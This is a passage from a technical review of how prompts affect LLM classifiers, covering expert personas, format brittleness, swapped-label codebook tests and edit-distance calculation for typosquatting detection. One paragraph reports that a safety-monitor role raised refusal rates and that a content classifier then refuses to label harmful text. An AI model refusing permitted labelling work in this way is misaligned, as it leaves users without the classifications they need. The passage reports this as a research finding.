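Results from later tests differ on whether an expert role slightly raises or slightly lowers accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A relevant expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that roles such as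 a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that even expert roles reduced accuracy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one.

Irrelevant details in a role seem to be riskier than expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, and the largest drops in accuracy were almost 30 percentage points. Their main measure uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical detail, but irrelevant details also lowered accuracy in a regression covering all the roles. Larger models were no more robust to them.

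Answering exam questions differs from applying a codebook. Apart from Çelebi and Penczynski's study, the closest test to a prompted classifier is *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026). It used four political science tasks and six open-weight models, with definitions and examples fixed before testing, and added an opening line that described the model as an expert political scientist and experienced annotator. Averaged across the models, the effect of this line was close to zero, but Llama 3.1 70B's F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.23 on one task, in which it had to decide whether sentences from speeches mention environmental impacts and how near or distant those impacts seem.

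McLaren and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models with random sampling on, so some of the small differences in their study may be noise, but a fall of 0.34 is much less likely to be. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well avoid this failure, but a developer can't assume a role is harmless just because it has no effect on average.

A role has clearer effects on how a model answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles and found small overall differences in quality but substantial changes in the character of the answers. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* gives the example that a compliance officer role and a sales executive role lead a model to raise different risks and opportunities. Most of this is irrelevant to a classifier that outputs one word, but changes in what the model treats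 as a risk could matter, because a role associated with caution might make True more likely in borderline cases. A developer can check this by removing the role and counting the verdicts that change in each direction.

Refusals and answer format affect classification more directly. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor, the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A higher refusal rate is useful in a chat assistant, but a content classifier that refuses to process harmful text fails to label it.

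In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) told GPT-5-mini that it was under the influence of various substances while it answered science questions. With the alcohol prompt, it got 10 of 100 questions right, compared with 45 for a sober control. Doudkin attributes the drop largely to format, since answers without a letter rose from 21 to 60. But among answers that contained a letter, 25% were right, compared with 57% for the control, so format was probably not the only problem. Replies were also limited to 300 tokens, which a rambling answer could easily reach. The role is unrealistic, but the test shows that a sentence about character can interfere with an instruction about output.

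### Thin prompts and large swings

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changes to capital letters, spaces or separators could greatly affect accuracy. Researchers call this sensitivity to format brittleness. Such findings led to much advice about finding the right format, but many of the early studies used prompts that barely described the task.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a minimal prompt can make classification brittle. Such a prompt for film reviews might consist of the review and a cue such as "Sentiment:". Models often continue it with something other than a label. Researchers then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, even if both are tiny, and a trivial change in the prompt can change which is higher.

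Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the labels. For the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the reviews rose from 69.2% with the minimal prompts to 85.4% with the detailed ones, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points. The model's internal activations contained nearly the same amount of information about the right answer with either kind of prompt, so the minimal prompts mainly affected the last steps, in which the model turns that information into a word.

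Çelebi and Penczynski extend this explanation to longer prompts and larger models. They tried five layouts, from headings with bullet points to plain unformatted text. With the full text, only 2 of 48 comparisons with the standard layout showed a significant difference, one positive and one negative. Translating the prompts into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompts contained no examples. They suggest that brittleness is mostly a sign of a prompt with little detail or a small model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* supports the point about prompts, since clarifying an incomplete codebook reduced disagreement among both human coders and sufficiently capable models.

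### Where the explanation fails

A more detailed prompt doesn't always help, and neither detail nor a large model guarantees stable results. When Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities to sort news into four topics, prompts with instructions did worse than minimal ones on all the untuned models, and their accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt. Those models were small, but McLaren and colleagues found that a single line about expertise made the results of the larger Llama 3.1 70B much worse, although their prompts contained definitions and examples. Even GPT 5.4 with a full codebook gained a few points from a sentence naming the game.

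Larger models are also sensitive to changes in the item. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
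|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 handled padding, such as stray quotation marks and line breaks, far better than the small Llama model, but typos and similar changes still reduced their performance. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on three kinds of word-level change, written-out reasoning helped only a little, reducing the average drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

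Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include some run-to-run noise.

Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. A more basic limitation for prompted classifiers is that these changes mostly affect the question, whereas Çelebi and Penczynski changed the instructions and kept the items the same. The two results are compatible, since a model could apply a reworded codebook consistently and still misclassify a misspelled message.

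Welch's detector should respond to typos in the domain, such as paypa1.com for paypal.com, but its verdict should stay the same when someone rewrites the instructions. A single robustness score covering both kinds of edit would therefore be misleading.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, give another reason not to rely on a single score. They measured how often four model families gave their most common answer across different versions of a question. The average was 0.91 for paraphrases, 0.81 for changes in layout and only 0.41 for changes in the order of the answer options, which in a classifier would be the order of the labels. The last figure was surprisingly low even for questions with a fixed right answer, at 0.49. A model that knows the answer should usually find it in any position, so the exact number deserves some caution. Answers were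 also less stable on questions about opinions and values than on factual ones, which suggests that classifications may be similarly unstable when a codebook has vague categories.

Stability may instead come from being good at the task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models on six datasets under 24 conditions, including paraphrases, random added text and different sampling settings. They counted an item as stable only if the model gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in stability. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, 81% to 94% of the items were stable.

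Accuracy and consistency are partly linked automatically, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that models were far more stable than chance would produce if every condition had the same independent probability of success. But that baseline is easy to beat, because some reviews are obvious and others are hard, so a model will tend to get the same ones right each time. The pattern also has exceptions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of gpt-oss differed by only one point in accuracy, yet the larger was stable on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

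This explanation overlaps with the one about thin prompts, since a better codebook can raise both accuracy and stability. But high stability did not come with high accuracy on promises, where GPT 5.4 was only 74.2% accurate with the full text, though its accuracy barely changed when Çelebi and Penczynski reworded the prompt.

The same result is a problem for Çelebi and Penczynski's suggestion that a developer can tell whether a prompt contains enough information by checking that its results stay the same when the wording and layout change. The promise prompt would have done well on the rewording part of this check, yet adding examples raised its accuracy by 14 points. A model that ignored the definition and relied on the ordinary meaning of "promise" would also give the same results after rewording.

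## Whether models apply written definitions or the usual meaning of a label

To tell whether a model applies a label's written definition or its usual meaning, a tester needs items that would be labeled differently under each. An ordinary test set may contain very few such items, so accuracy on it can't show which one the model applies.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labour strikes from its definition of "protest", while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, includes them. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, warn that a model might label strikes using the meaning of "protest" it learned from ordinary text, whichever definition the researcher supplies. They posted a first version of the study in 2024, and later studies have adapted their tests for this problem.

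### Tests that separate the definition from the name

Suppose a codebook gives each category a label name and a definition. A tester can alter the names or the order without changing the definitions.

In an order test, the tester reverses or shuffles the entries. Every item still belongs under the same name, so no verdict should change.

In a neutral-label test, the tester replaces each label's name with a code such as LABEL_7. The code has no ordinary meaning, so the model has to use the definitions to choose the right label.

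A swap test gives each definition a name that used to belong to another category, so that the definition and the name imply different answers for every item. The tester picks a permutation π with π(*j*) ≠ *j* for every *j*, and pairs each definition *D*(*j*) with the name *L*(π(*j*)). For an item that fits *D*(*j*), a model that applies the definitions answers *L*(π(*j*)), while a model that follows the usual meaning of the names answers *L*(*j*).

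He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, give the example of a news sentence about Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest against abuses by the security forces. The model has to classify what Sidhoum did towards the security forces using PLOVER, a codebook based on CAMEO with 15 main categories. The right label is PROTEST. The swapped codebook gives the definition of a protest the name MOBILIZE, which normally covers military and police moves short of force.

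| Version of the codebook | Answer from the definition | Answer from the familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PROTEST | PROTEST |
| Entries reversed | PROTEST | PROTEST |
| Neutral codes | the code on the protest entry | none available |
| Names swapped | MOBILIZE | PROTEST |

The sentence contains the words "in protest", so a model could reach the right label under the original codebook by matching words, but doing so under the swapped codebook gives the wrong label. PLOVER's original rules also separate similar sentences. If Sidhoum only announces a hunger strike, the label is THREATEN, and if Sidhoum ends one after negotiations, it is YIELD.

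### Reordered entries and an invented exception

Halterman and Keith tested whether reordering the entries in a codebook for political violence in Pakistan changed how four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters applied it. Three of the models used only the permitted labels and usually gave the right label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook, so they could evidently find the relevant text in the prompt. Yet all four models changed some of their classifications when the entries were reordered.

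He and colleagues measured this effect with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their enriched codebook contains short definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. When they reversed its entries, 21.2% of the predictions on 312 news reports changed. With a shorter codebook, 25.5% changed. The models ran without random sampling, and Chiba and colleagues' figure for identical inputs was at most 6.1%, so noise probably explains only a small part of these changes.

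Accuracy with the enriched codebook barely changed, from 0.619 before the reversal to 0.625 after it, because new errors and new correct answers almost cancelled out.

As with rewording, giving the same verdicts after reordering would not prove that a model follows the rules. Halterman and Keith checked this more directly in another test. They added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and it passes only if it answers correctly in all four combinations of with and without each addition. Both models tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly.

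The same test would work on Welch's prompt for look-alike domains. A developer could add a rule that a name containing "garden" is never typosquatting, then have the model classify two domains with and without the rule.

| Domain | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| paypa1.com | True | True |
| paypa1-garden.com | True | False |

A model that always answers True gets three of the four cells right, so a model passes only if it gets all four right. The developer needs no labelled data, because the rule determines which verdict should change. The rule is silly but clear, and no model could have learned it from security articles.

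### When the name and the definition conflict

Halterman and Keith's two models also became less accurate when the labels were neutral codes or swapped names. Results from He and colleagues show how much the effects of these two changes differ. The table gives averages over the four models they tested for the 15 PLOVER categories. The first column is accuracy and the others are weighted F1, so comparisons between the first column and the others are approximate.

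| Prompt | Original names | Neutral codes | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Enriched codebook and step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| One example per label, no definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

The neutral-code results are good evidence that the models can use definitions, because the name LABEL_7 contains no information about protests. Without definitions, the score was only 0.152. Scores fell sharply when the codebook gave familiar names to the wrong categories. In one case, the swapped codebook gave the name AID to the definition of a threat, but the model still answered THREATEN for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

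He and colleagues note that they renamed the entries in the swapped codebook but left the original names in the general instructions and in some definitions. Under one instruction, a protest staged to make a request still counted as PROTEST, although the protest entry was now called MOBILIZE. The examples of how to format an answer also used the old names. A model that answered PROTEST for Sidhoum's hunger strike was therefore following one part of the prompt and breaking another, so the low scores don't isolate the influence of ordinary word meanings.

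Mishra and colleagues ran a larger swap test on three of the datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They reassigned the label names in ten different ways and had Mistral 7B label 1,000 documents from each dataset under each reassignment. The table gives the average share of answers in percent. The last column gives the share that would match the new mapping if labels were chosen uniformly at random.

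| Dataset | New mapping | Original mapping | Another label | Invalid | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, 8 labels | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan, 12 labels | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos, 49 labels | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 2.0 |

Mistral's adherence to the reassigned definitions was close to chance on all three datasets, but the definitions still affected its answers. Its weighted F1 on the violence reports was 0.545 with the normal codebook, so reassigning the names seems to have disrupted many answers that would otherwise have been right. Most of the new answers matched neither the normal nor the reassigned mapping.

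Original label names left in the text of the entries may have affected these results too. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label attached to each entry, and the Pakistan codebook's entry for riots refers to violent political demonstrations by name.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on two of the datasets. In a smaller test, with 200 documents per dataset and one reassignment, it matched the new mapping in 24.5% of cases on both the protest and violence datasets. On the manifestos, it never matched the new mapping and matched the original in 49.5% of cases. One reassignment is weak evidence, because Mistral's adherence on the violence reports varied a lot across the ten reassignments.

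Mishra and colleagues also swapped just two names in each codebook, such as PROTEST and RALLY. With the altered definitions and no examples, Llama 70B's F1 against the new mapping was 0.498 on the protest reports, compared with 0.682 for the normal codebook. About 87% of those reports belonged to one of the two swapped categories, so the model probably used the new names for a fair number of them. But the score isn't an adherence rate, because protests and rallies are easy to confuse, and a model that ignored the swap would sometimes match the new mapping by mistaking one for the other.

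### Examples and training can outweigh the codebook

Many developers put both definitions and labelled examples in the prompt. To test how the two interact, Mishra and colleagues automatically added the 8 to 20 human-labelled texts most similar to each new document as examples. They could then relabel the examples and the definitions separately.

When every definition had a new name but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 against the new mapping was 0.021 to 0.025 on the test documents. Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised F1 to between 0.485 and 0.704. A developer who revises a codebook but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore see almost no change in the model's labels.

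Relabelled examples could also change predictions when the codebook stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples and looked at the documents that a model had previously given one of those labels. With no codebook in the prompt, Llama 70B switched to the other label on 69% of these documents for protests, 89% for violence and 71% for manifestos. Adding the original codebook reduced this to 20% for protests and 9% for manifestos, but only to 79% for violence.

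The familiar label names caused part of the difficulty. When definitions and examples disagreed on the protest reports, replacing the names with neutral codes raised F1 against the new definitions from 0.221 to 0.480 for Mistral and from 0.279 to 0.454 for Llama 70B. On the violence reports, the same change raised F1 by only about 0.03.

Higher accuracy from examples doesn't necessarily mean that a model is applying the definitions better. Mishra and colleagues also ran a program that assigned the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model to classify. On violence and manifestos, it achieved 74% to 93% of the gain that the examples gave Mistral.

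Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on human-labelled examples from each dataset, and accuracy with the normal codebook improved in all six cases. When they repeated the swap test, agreement with the original mapping rose in every case, by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points. Changes in adherence to the reassigned definitions ranged from −3.92 to +1.96 points, and the only reliable gain was Llama's on the manifestos.

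This isn't very surprising, because the training labels all followed the original mapping and training never rewarded the model for using a different one. But a fine-tuned classifier can therefore score higher on the usual test while becoming more likely to keep using the old labels when a prompt renames the categories. The result concerns renamed categories, and a fine-tuned model might adapt better to a small change in what a category covers.

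### Definitions with a different scope

A developer is more likely to narrow or widen a definition than to swap label names. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studies this kind of change in toxicity labelling, where datasets define toxicity differently. Some include any disruptive behaviour in an online game, while others count only attacks on people because of characteristics such as race or religion. The researchers gave nine models definitions written for other datasets and compared the results.

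The models responded to the scope of the definition. Narrow definitions of hate speech lowered the share of messages flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity raised it by 9 to 13. This is better evidence of rule-following than the swap tests provide, and changing a definition's scope is much closer to what developers do. The study still can't give an adherence rate, because the messages had reference labels only for their own dataset's definition, and these don't show how many verdicts should have changed under a substitute definition.

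Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to describe in its own words what makes content toxic, and used text-comparison models to measure how similar the description was to each dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, greater similarity went with higher accuracy. The correlation was 0.41 after controlling for the dataset, which corresponds to about 17% of the remaining variation. It stayed positive when the prompt included the official definition, which suggests that the supplied definition didn't completely replace the model's usual meaning of "toxic". The correlation doesn't prove that this usual meaning caused the difference in accuracy, since models differ in many other ways.

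Adding definitions, examples or automatically selected examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task. It corrected 20.8% of the errors where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Because toxicity is subjective, some of these messages may have had wrong reference labels, in which case a model that applied the definition well would keep its original answer.

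The models also reported similar confidence whether or not they were given the right definition. Their average confidence was 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the others. That is reasonable if the number expresses confidence in applying the given definition, but a developer who pastes in the wrong definition won't be able to tell from it.

### Whether a swapped codebook is a fair test

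The swapped prompts did not explain that the change was deliberate, and a codebook that puts hunger strikes under MOBILIZE looks like a mistake. A sensible person might assume that someone had misaligned two columns of a spreadsheet and keep labeling hunger strikes PROTEST. A model that kept the old mapping could likewise have been making a reasonable guess about what the researcher wanted.

People may not behave this way. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found that people faithfully followed deliberately misleading instructions, while models did not. Those models are now old, and the instructions were not swapped codebooks. The most useful comparison would have been for He and colleagues to give their altered codebooks to human coders, which they did not do.

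Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that human annotators would ask clarifying questions about a category, whereas a model can accept an unclear definition without comment. A classifier that may output only a label can't ask, so it may be wrong whether it follows an odd definition or silently corrects it.

The pattern of errors is another way to judge the objection. A model that understood the definitions and corrected the names should keep roughly its normal accuracy on the original labels. Llama 70B fits this well on the manifestos, where it matched the original labels in 49.5% of cases and had an F1 of 0.495 with the normal codebook. But a model that never used the definitions would produce the same result. Mistral doesn't fit on the violence reports. About two thirds of its answers matched neither the old mapping nor the new one, so it wasn't following the codebook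 or successfully correcting it.

The objection doesn't apply to the order test, because there is nothing suspicious about reordering a codebook's entries. It applies somewhat to the elephant rule, because that rule is strange, but the rule has no obvious alternative reading. The swap tests are best read as evidence about whether a model follows the name or the definition when the two conflict and the prompt doesn't explain why. They probably understate how well a model would follow a definition that the prompt clearly presented as a special meaning.

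### Why detailed rules still raise accuracy

He and colleagues found that better codebooks helped all four of their models. Average macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the enriched codebook. This improvement is compatible with the failures under swapped names, because a definition can add information to a label name without contradicting it.

In the enriched codebook, for example, promised aid belongs under AGREE, while delivered supplies and peacekeepers sent to help belong under AID, not MOBILIZE. A model can't work out all of these conventions from the label names. But when the task was only to separate cooperation from conflict, the names alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.893, and the enriched codebook raised it by just 0.021.

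Çelebi and Penczynski's results and Mishra and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Çelebi and Penczynski's codebook helped GPT 5.4 a lot with numbered levels of strategic reasoning but hardly at all with promises. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, replacing the bare label names with the full codebook made no reliable difference to Mistral's performance on the protest reports, where the old mapping later proved hardest to displace. On the violence reports, the full codebook raised F1 by about 0.10, and Mistral stopped following the old mapping much more often.

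Under neutral codes, the enriched codebook lost its advantage, with an F1 of 0.519 against 0.566 for the short definitions. The category names left in its rules are a likely reason. Many of the additional rules distinguish categories by name, and a rule to choose AID over MOBILIZE is not much use once those labels have become numbered codes.

Models are most likely to fail to follow a rule when it excludes something the label normally covers. The manifesto codebook explicitly excludes education from WELFARE_POSITIVE, but when Halterman and Keith gave Mistral 7B a sentence supporting more education funding, it answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". In another case, the model chose RALLY for an article whose first sentence contained the word "rally", although the events fit the definition of a demonstration.

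Adding a short definition can make classification worse. When Halterman and Keith gave Mistral only the label names from the Pakistan codebook, its F1 was 0.29. Adding just the one-sentence definitions lowered it to 0.20, while the complete codebook, with its clarifications, examples and output reminder, raised it to 0.53. This is one model on one dataset, but it suggests that added sentences don't always help.

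A model can follow a definition and still give the wrong label. Tai and Li gave a Llama and a Gemma model the same Pakistan codebook, and both often confused OTHER with ASSASSINATION. An error that both models make may come from the codebook. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith separate errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete one, such as a definition that lacks a needed exclusion. They argue that a more accurate model can't remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition.

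### Results from 2026 frontier models

The models in the order and swap tests had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or another recent frontier model would handle the same codebooks. The closest evidence comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which tested whether newer models can follow a definition that gives a familiar word a special meaning.

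Wu and Xiao first tested models on 1,244 human-written questions that explicitly give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the written text clearly caused the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the questions, so not all recent models do this reliably.

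These questions are easier than a swapped codebook because the prompt announces the redefinition, so it doesn't look like a mistake, and because the model must track only one new meaning rather than a dozen or more. The results show that strong models can put a definition ahead of a word's usual meaning, but not how reliably they would do so across a long codebook.

Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions with and without the definitions. For common words given new meanings, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 36.5% of the time without the definitions, compared with 4.2% for words used in their normal sense. Short explanations based on the definitions cut its errors across all the invented vocabularies from 18.2% to 1.8%. Part of that gain may have come from word overlap, because the correct option often shared words with the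 explanation. A separate test with DeepSeek V4 Flash used only questions without this overlap, and the original definitions still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%.

Real contracts were harder. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names in a particular exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly extended this duty to a similar name that was not in the exhibit. It corrected the error when given the definition. Over 1,500 contract questions, adding the definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The model corrected 163 of its wrong answers, still got 157 wrong, and gave wrong answers to 83 questions it had previously answered correctly.

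Some of the remaining errors have causes other than a failure to apply a definition. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and a language model wrote the questions and answer key, some of which turned out to be faulty. But definitions in a classification codebook can also depend on one another, and a model that handles a single announced redefinition almost perfectly may still make errors on them.

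Good evidence shows that familiar names and old examples can override written definitions in small open models. For the strongest 2026 models, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that they usually follow a special meaning when the prompt states it openly. None of these studies ran the swap, neutral-label or order tests on those models with a full codebook, so a developer who uses a familiar word in an unusual sense still has to check whether the verdicts change with the definition.

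## Whether a model can carry out an edit-distance instruction

Most of the rules discussed so far require a model to judge whether a text fits a description. The prompt in Welch's *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) also requires the model to calculate the edit distance between two domain names. This distance has one right answer, so a tester can check the model's result exactly, which is rarely possible when a model applies a definition of "protest".

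### How the calculation works

Take two strings, *a* and *b*, and let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of *a* and the first *j* characters of *b*. Turning *i* characters into nothing takes *i* deletions, and building *j* characters from nothing takes *j* insertions, so *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value comes from three smaller ones:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = min[ *d*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *d*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* ]

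The first option deletes a character of *a* and the second inserts a character of *b*. The third pairs the two current characters, with *c* = 0 if they are the same and *c* = 1 if one has to replace the other. A program stores the values in a table, so the work grows with the product of the two lengths, as *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Task-Oriented Dialogue Flows* (2024) explains. This is the table for turning "gogle" into "google":

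| | – | g | o | o | g | l | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| g | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The edit distance is 1, the number in the bottom right corner of the table. To fill the cell where row "l" meets column "e", for example, the program compares three totals: 3 + 1 for deleting, 1 + 1 for inserting, and 2 + 1 for replacing "l" with "e". It enters the smallest, 2. In the corner cell both letters are "e", so the program copies the 1 from the cell diagonally above. Tracing the choices that produced this 1 back through the table shows that the single edit is inserting an "o".

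Damerau-Levenshtein distance adds a fourth option, *d*(*i*−2, *j*−2) + 1, which counts a swap of two adjacent characters as a single edit. The program can use it when the last two characters of one string are the last two of the other in reverse order.

### What the distance catches and misses

Several of the pairs below come from Welch's own examples. The last two pairs are unrelated organisations or products with similar names.

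| Pair | Levenshtein | Damerau-Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| gogle, google | 1 | 1 |
| gogole, google | 2 | 1 |
| rnicrosoft, microsoft | 2 | 2 |
| nutelix, netflix | 2 | 2 |
| apple-support, apple | 8 | 8 |
| visa, vista | 1 | 1 |
| visa, nasa | 2 | 2 |

An edit-distance limit of two catches the four misspellings, but it also flags Vista and NASA as imitations of Visa. A limit of one still flags Vista and misses rnicrosoft, which many people would misread. Catching apple-support as an imitation of apple would require a limit of eight, which is too loose to be useful. The distance between two strings is never more than the length of the longer one, so that limit would match every pair of names with eight characters or fewer.

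The basic measure also treats all substitutions alike. *TypoSwype* (2022) describes edit distance as the industry's accepted approach to typosquatting and criticises it for ignoring keyboard layout. On a standard English keyboard, "p" is next to "o" and "z" is far away, so facebpok is a much more likely typo than facebzok, but both are one edit from facebook. A program can correct for this by counting a substitution as a smaller edit when the keys are neighbours or the characters look alike, such as 1 and l. Welch's prompt includes a separate instruction to consider visual and phonetic similarity.

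Even an exact distance depends on which strings are compared. The names paypal.co and paypal.com are one edit apart with their endings and zero apart without them. Domains with non-English letters have a second spelling in plain characters, called Punycode, in which müller becomes xn--mller-kva. The two spellings are nine edits apart, though they belong to the same domain. A model can return True or False without settling such details, which a programmer has to do before the code will run.

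### The missing string

Welch's prompt includes no list of genuine domains, so the model has to recall the likely target before it can calculate a distance. If it receives gogle.com and recalls google.com, it has already done most of the detection, and calculating a distance of one adds little. If it fails to recall the target, as it might with a regional bank, it has nothing to compare the name with. The calculation would be most useful for borderline names, where the distance could determine the classification, but the prompt gives no threshold for these.

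The model also receives tokens instead of letters, and edit distance depends on which unit is counted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how closely a model reproduces its training text by computing Levenshtein distance over tokens, and notes that the same definition works for characters. The two distances can differ. If a model's vocabulary has "google" as one token but splits "gogle" into "gog" and "le", the distance is one over letters but two over tokens, since one token has to be replaced and another inserted. To follow the instruction as Welch means it, the model has to recover the spelling of each token.

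### How well models know their letters

Models learn a lot about spelling from ordinary text. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on spelling tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt. The models were very good at writing a word out letter by letter but much worse at using the same information. When asked which of two words was closer in spelling to a third, all but the Llama 3 models and Command-R+ scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time, so they could handle a comparison of this form.

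Edman and colleagues also had the models insert, delete and replace letters, the operations that edit distance counts. In one task, the model had to add a given letter after every occurrence of another. Command-R+ was up to 72.8 percentage points less accurate at editing letters in a word than at editing words in a sentence. It did better at deleting letters, with 72% accuracy, although the test used only the 1,000 most frequent words.

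Models seem to have more trouble finding a letter's position in a word than telling whether the word contains it. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) sampled more than 10,000 words of 4 to 10 letters and asked seven models four kinds of question about them. A line of code can answer each question, so they could score the replies automatically.

| Task | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
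| Count a given letter | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find a letter's first position | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find a letter's last position | 63.1% | 32.4% |

Edit distance depends on the order of letters as well as on which letters are present. The words "gogole" and "google" have the same letter counts, so a model could not distinguish them using those counts alone.

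Uzan and Pinter also tested whether tokenization explained the errors. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with finding a letter's position correctly. Letters inside longer tokens were harder to locate, with a correlation of about −0.25 between token length and accuracy for GPT-4o. This could be a particular problem for look-alike domains, because a famous name is more likely than its misspelling to be a single long token. But these correlations are modest, and longer words were also harder.

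All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at simple letter tasks. But they can still get some answers right without counting. In the first version of a letter-counting test in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), word length alone predicted many of the answers, because words that contain the same letter three times are usually long. Only 2 of 16 models beat the score available from such shortcuts. After the researchers rebuilt the test to control for word length, repeated letters and the choice of letter, the shortcut score fell to 0.404, and 14 of the 16 models beat it when given three examples. The best model beat it by 0.259, which still left it far from a perfect score.

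Edit distance has a similar shortcut. The distance between two strings is at least the difference in their lengths, and for gogle and google both are 1. A model could therefore get many omissions and additions right by comparing lengths, so a fair test needs plenty of pairs of strings with equal lengths.

Giving models better access to letters doesn't teach them the procedure either. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that receive spelling information along with each token. This information improved accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on naming the letter at a given position. But models with and without it scored 0% on reversing a word, which is simpler than filling in an edit-distance table. They usually wrote the word forwards.

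### Room to write the table

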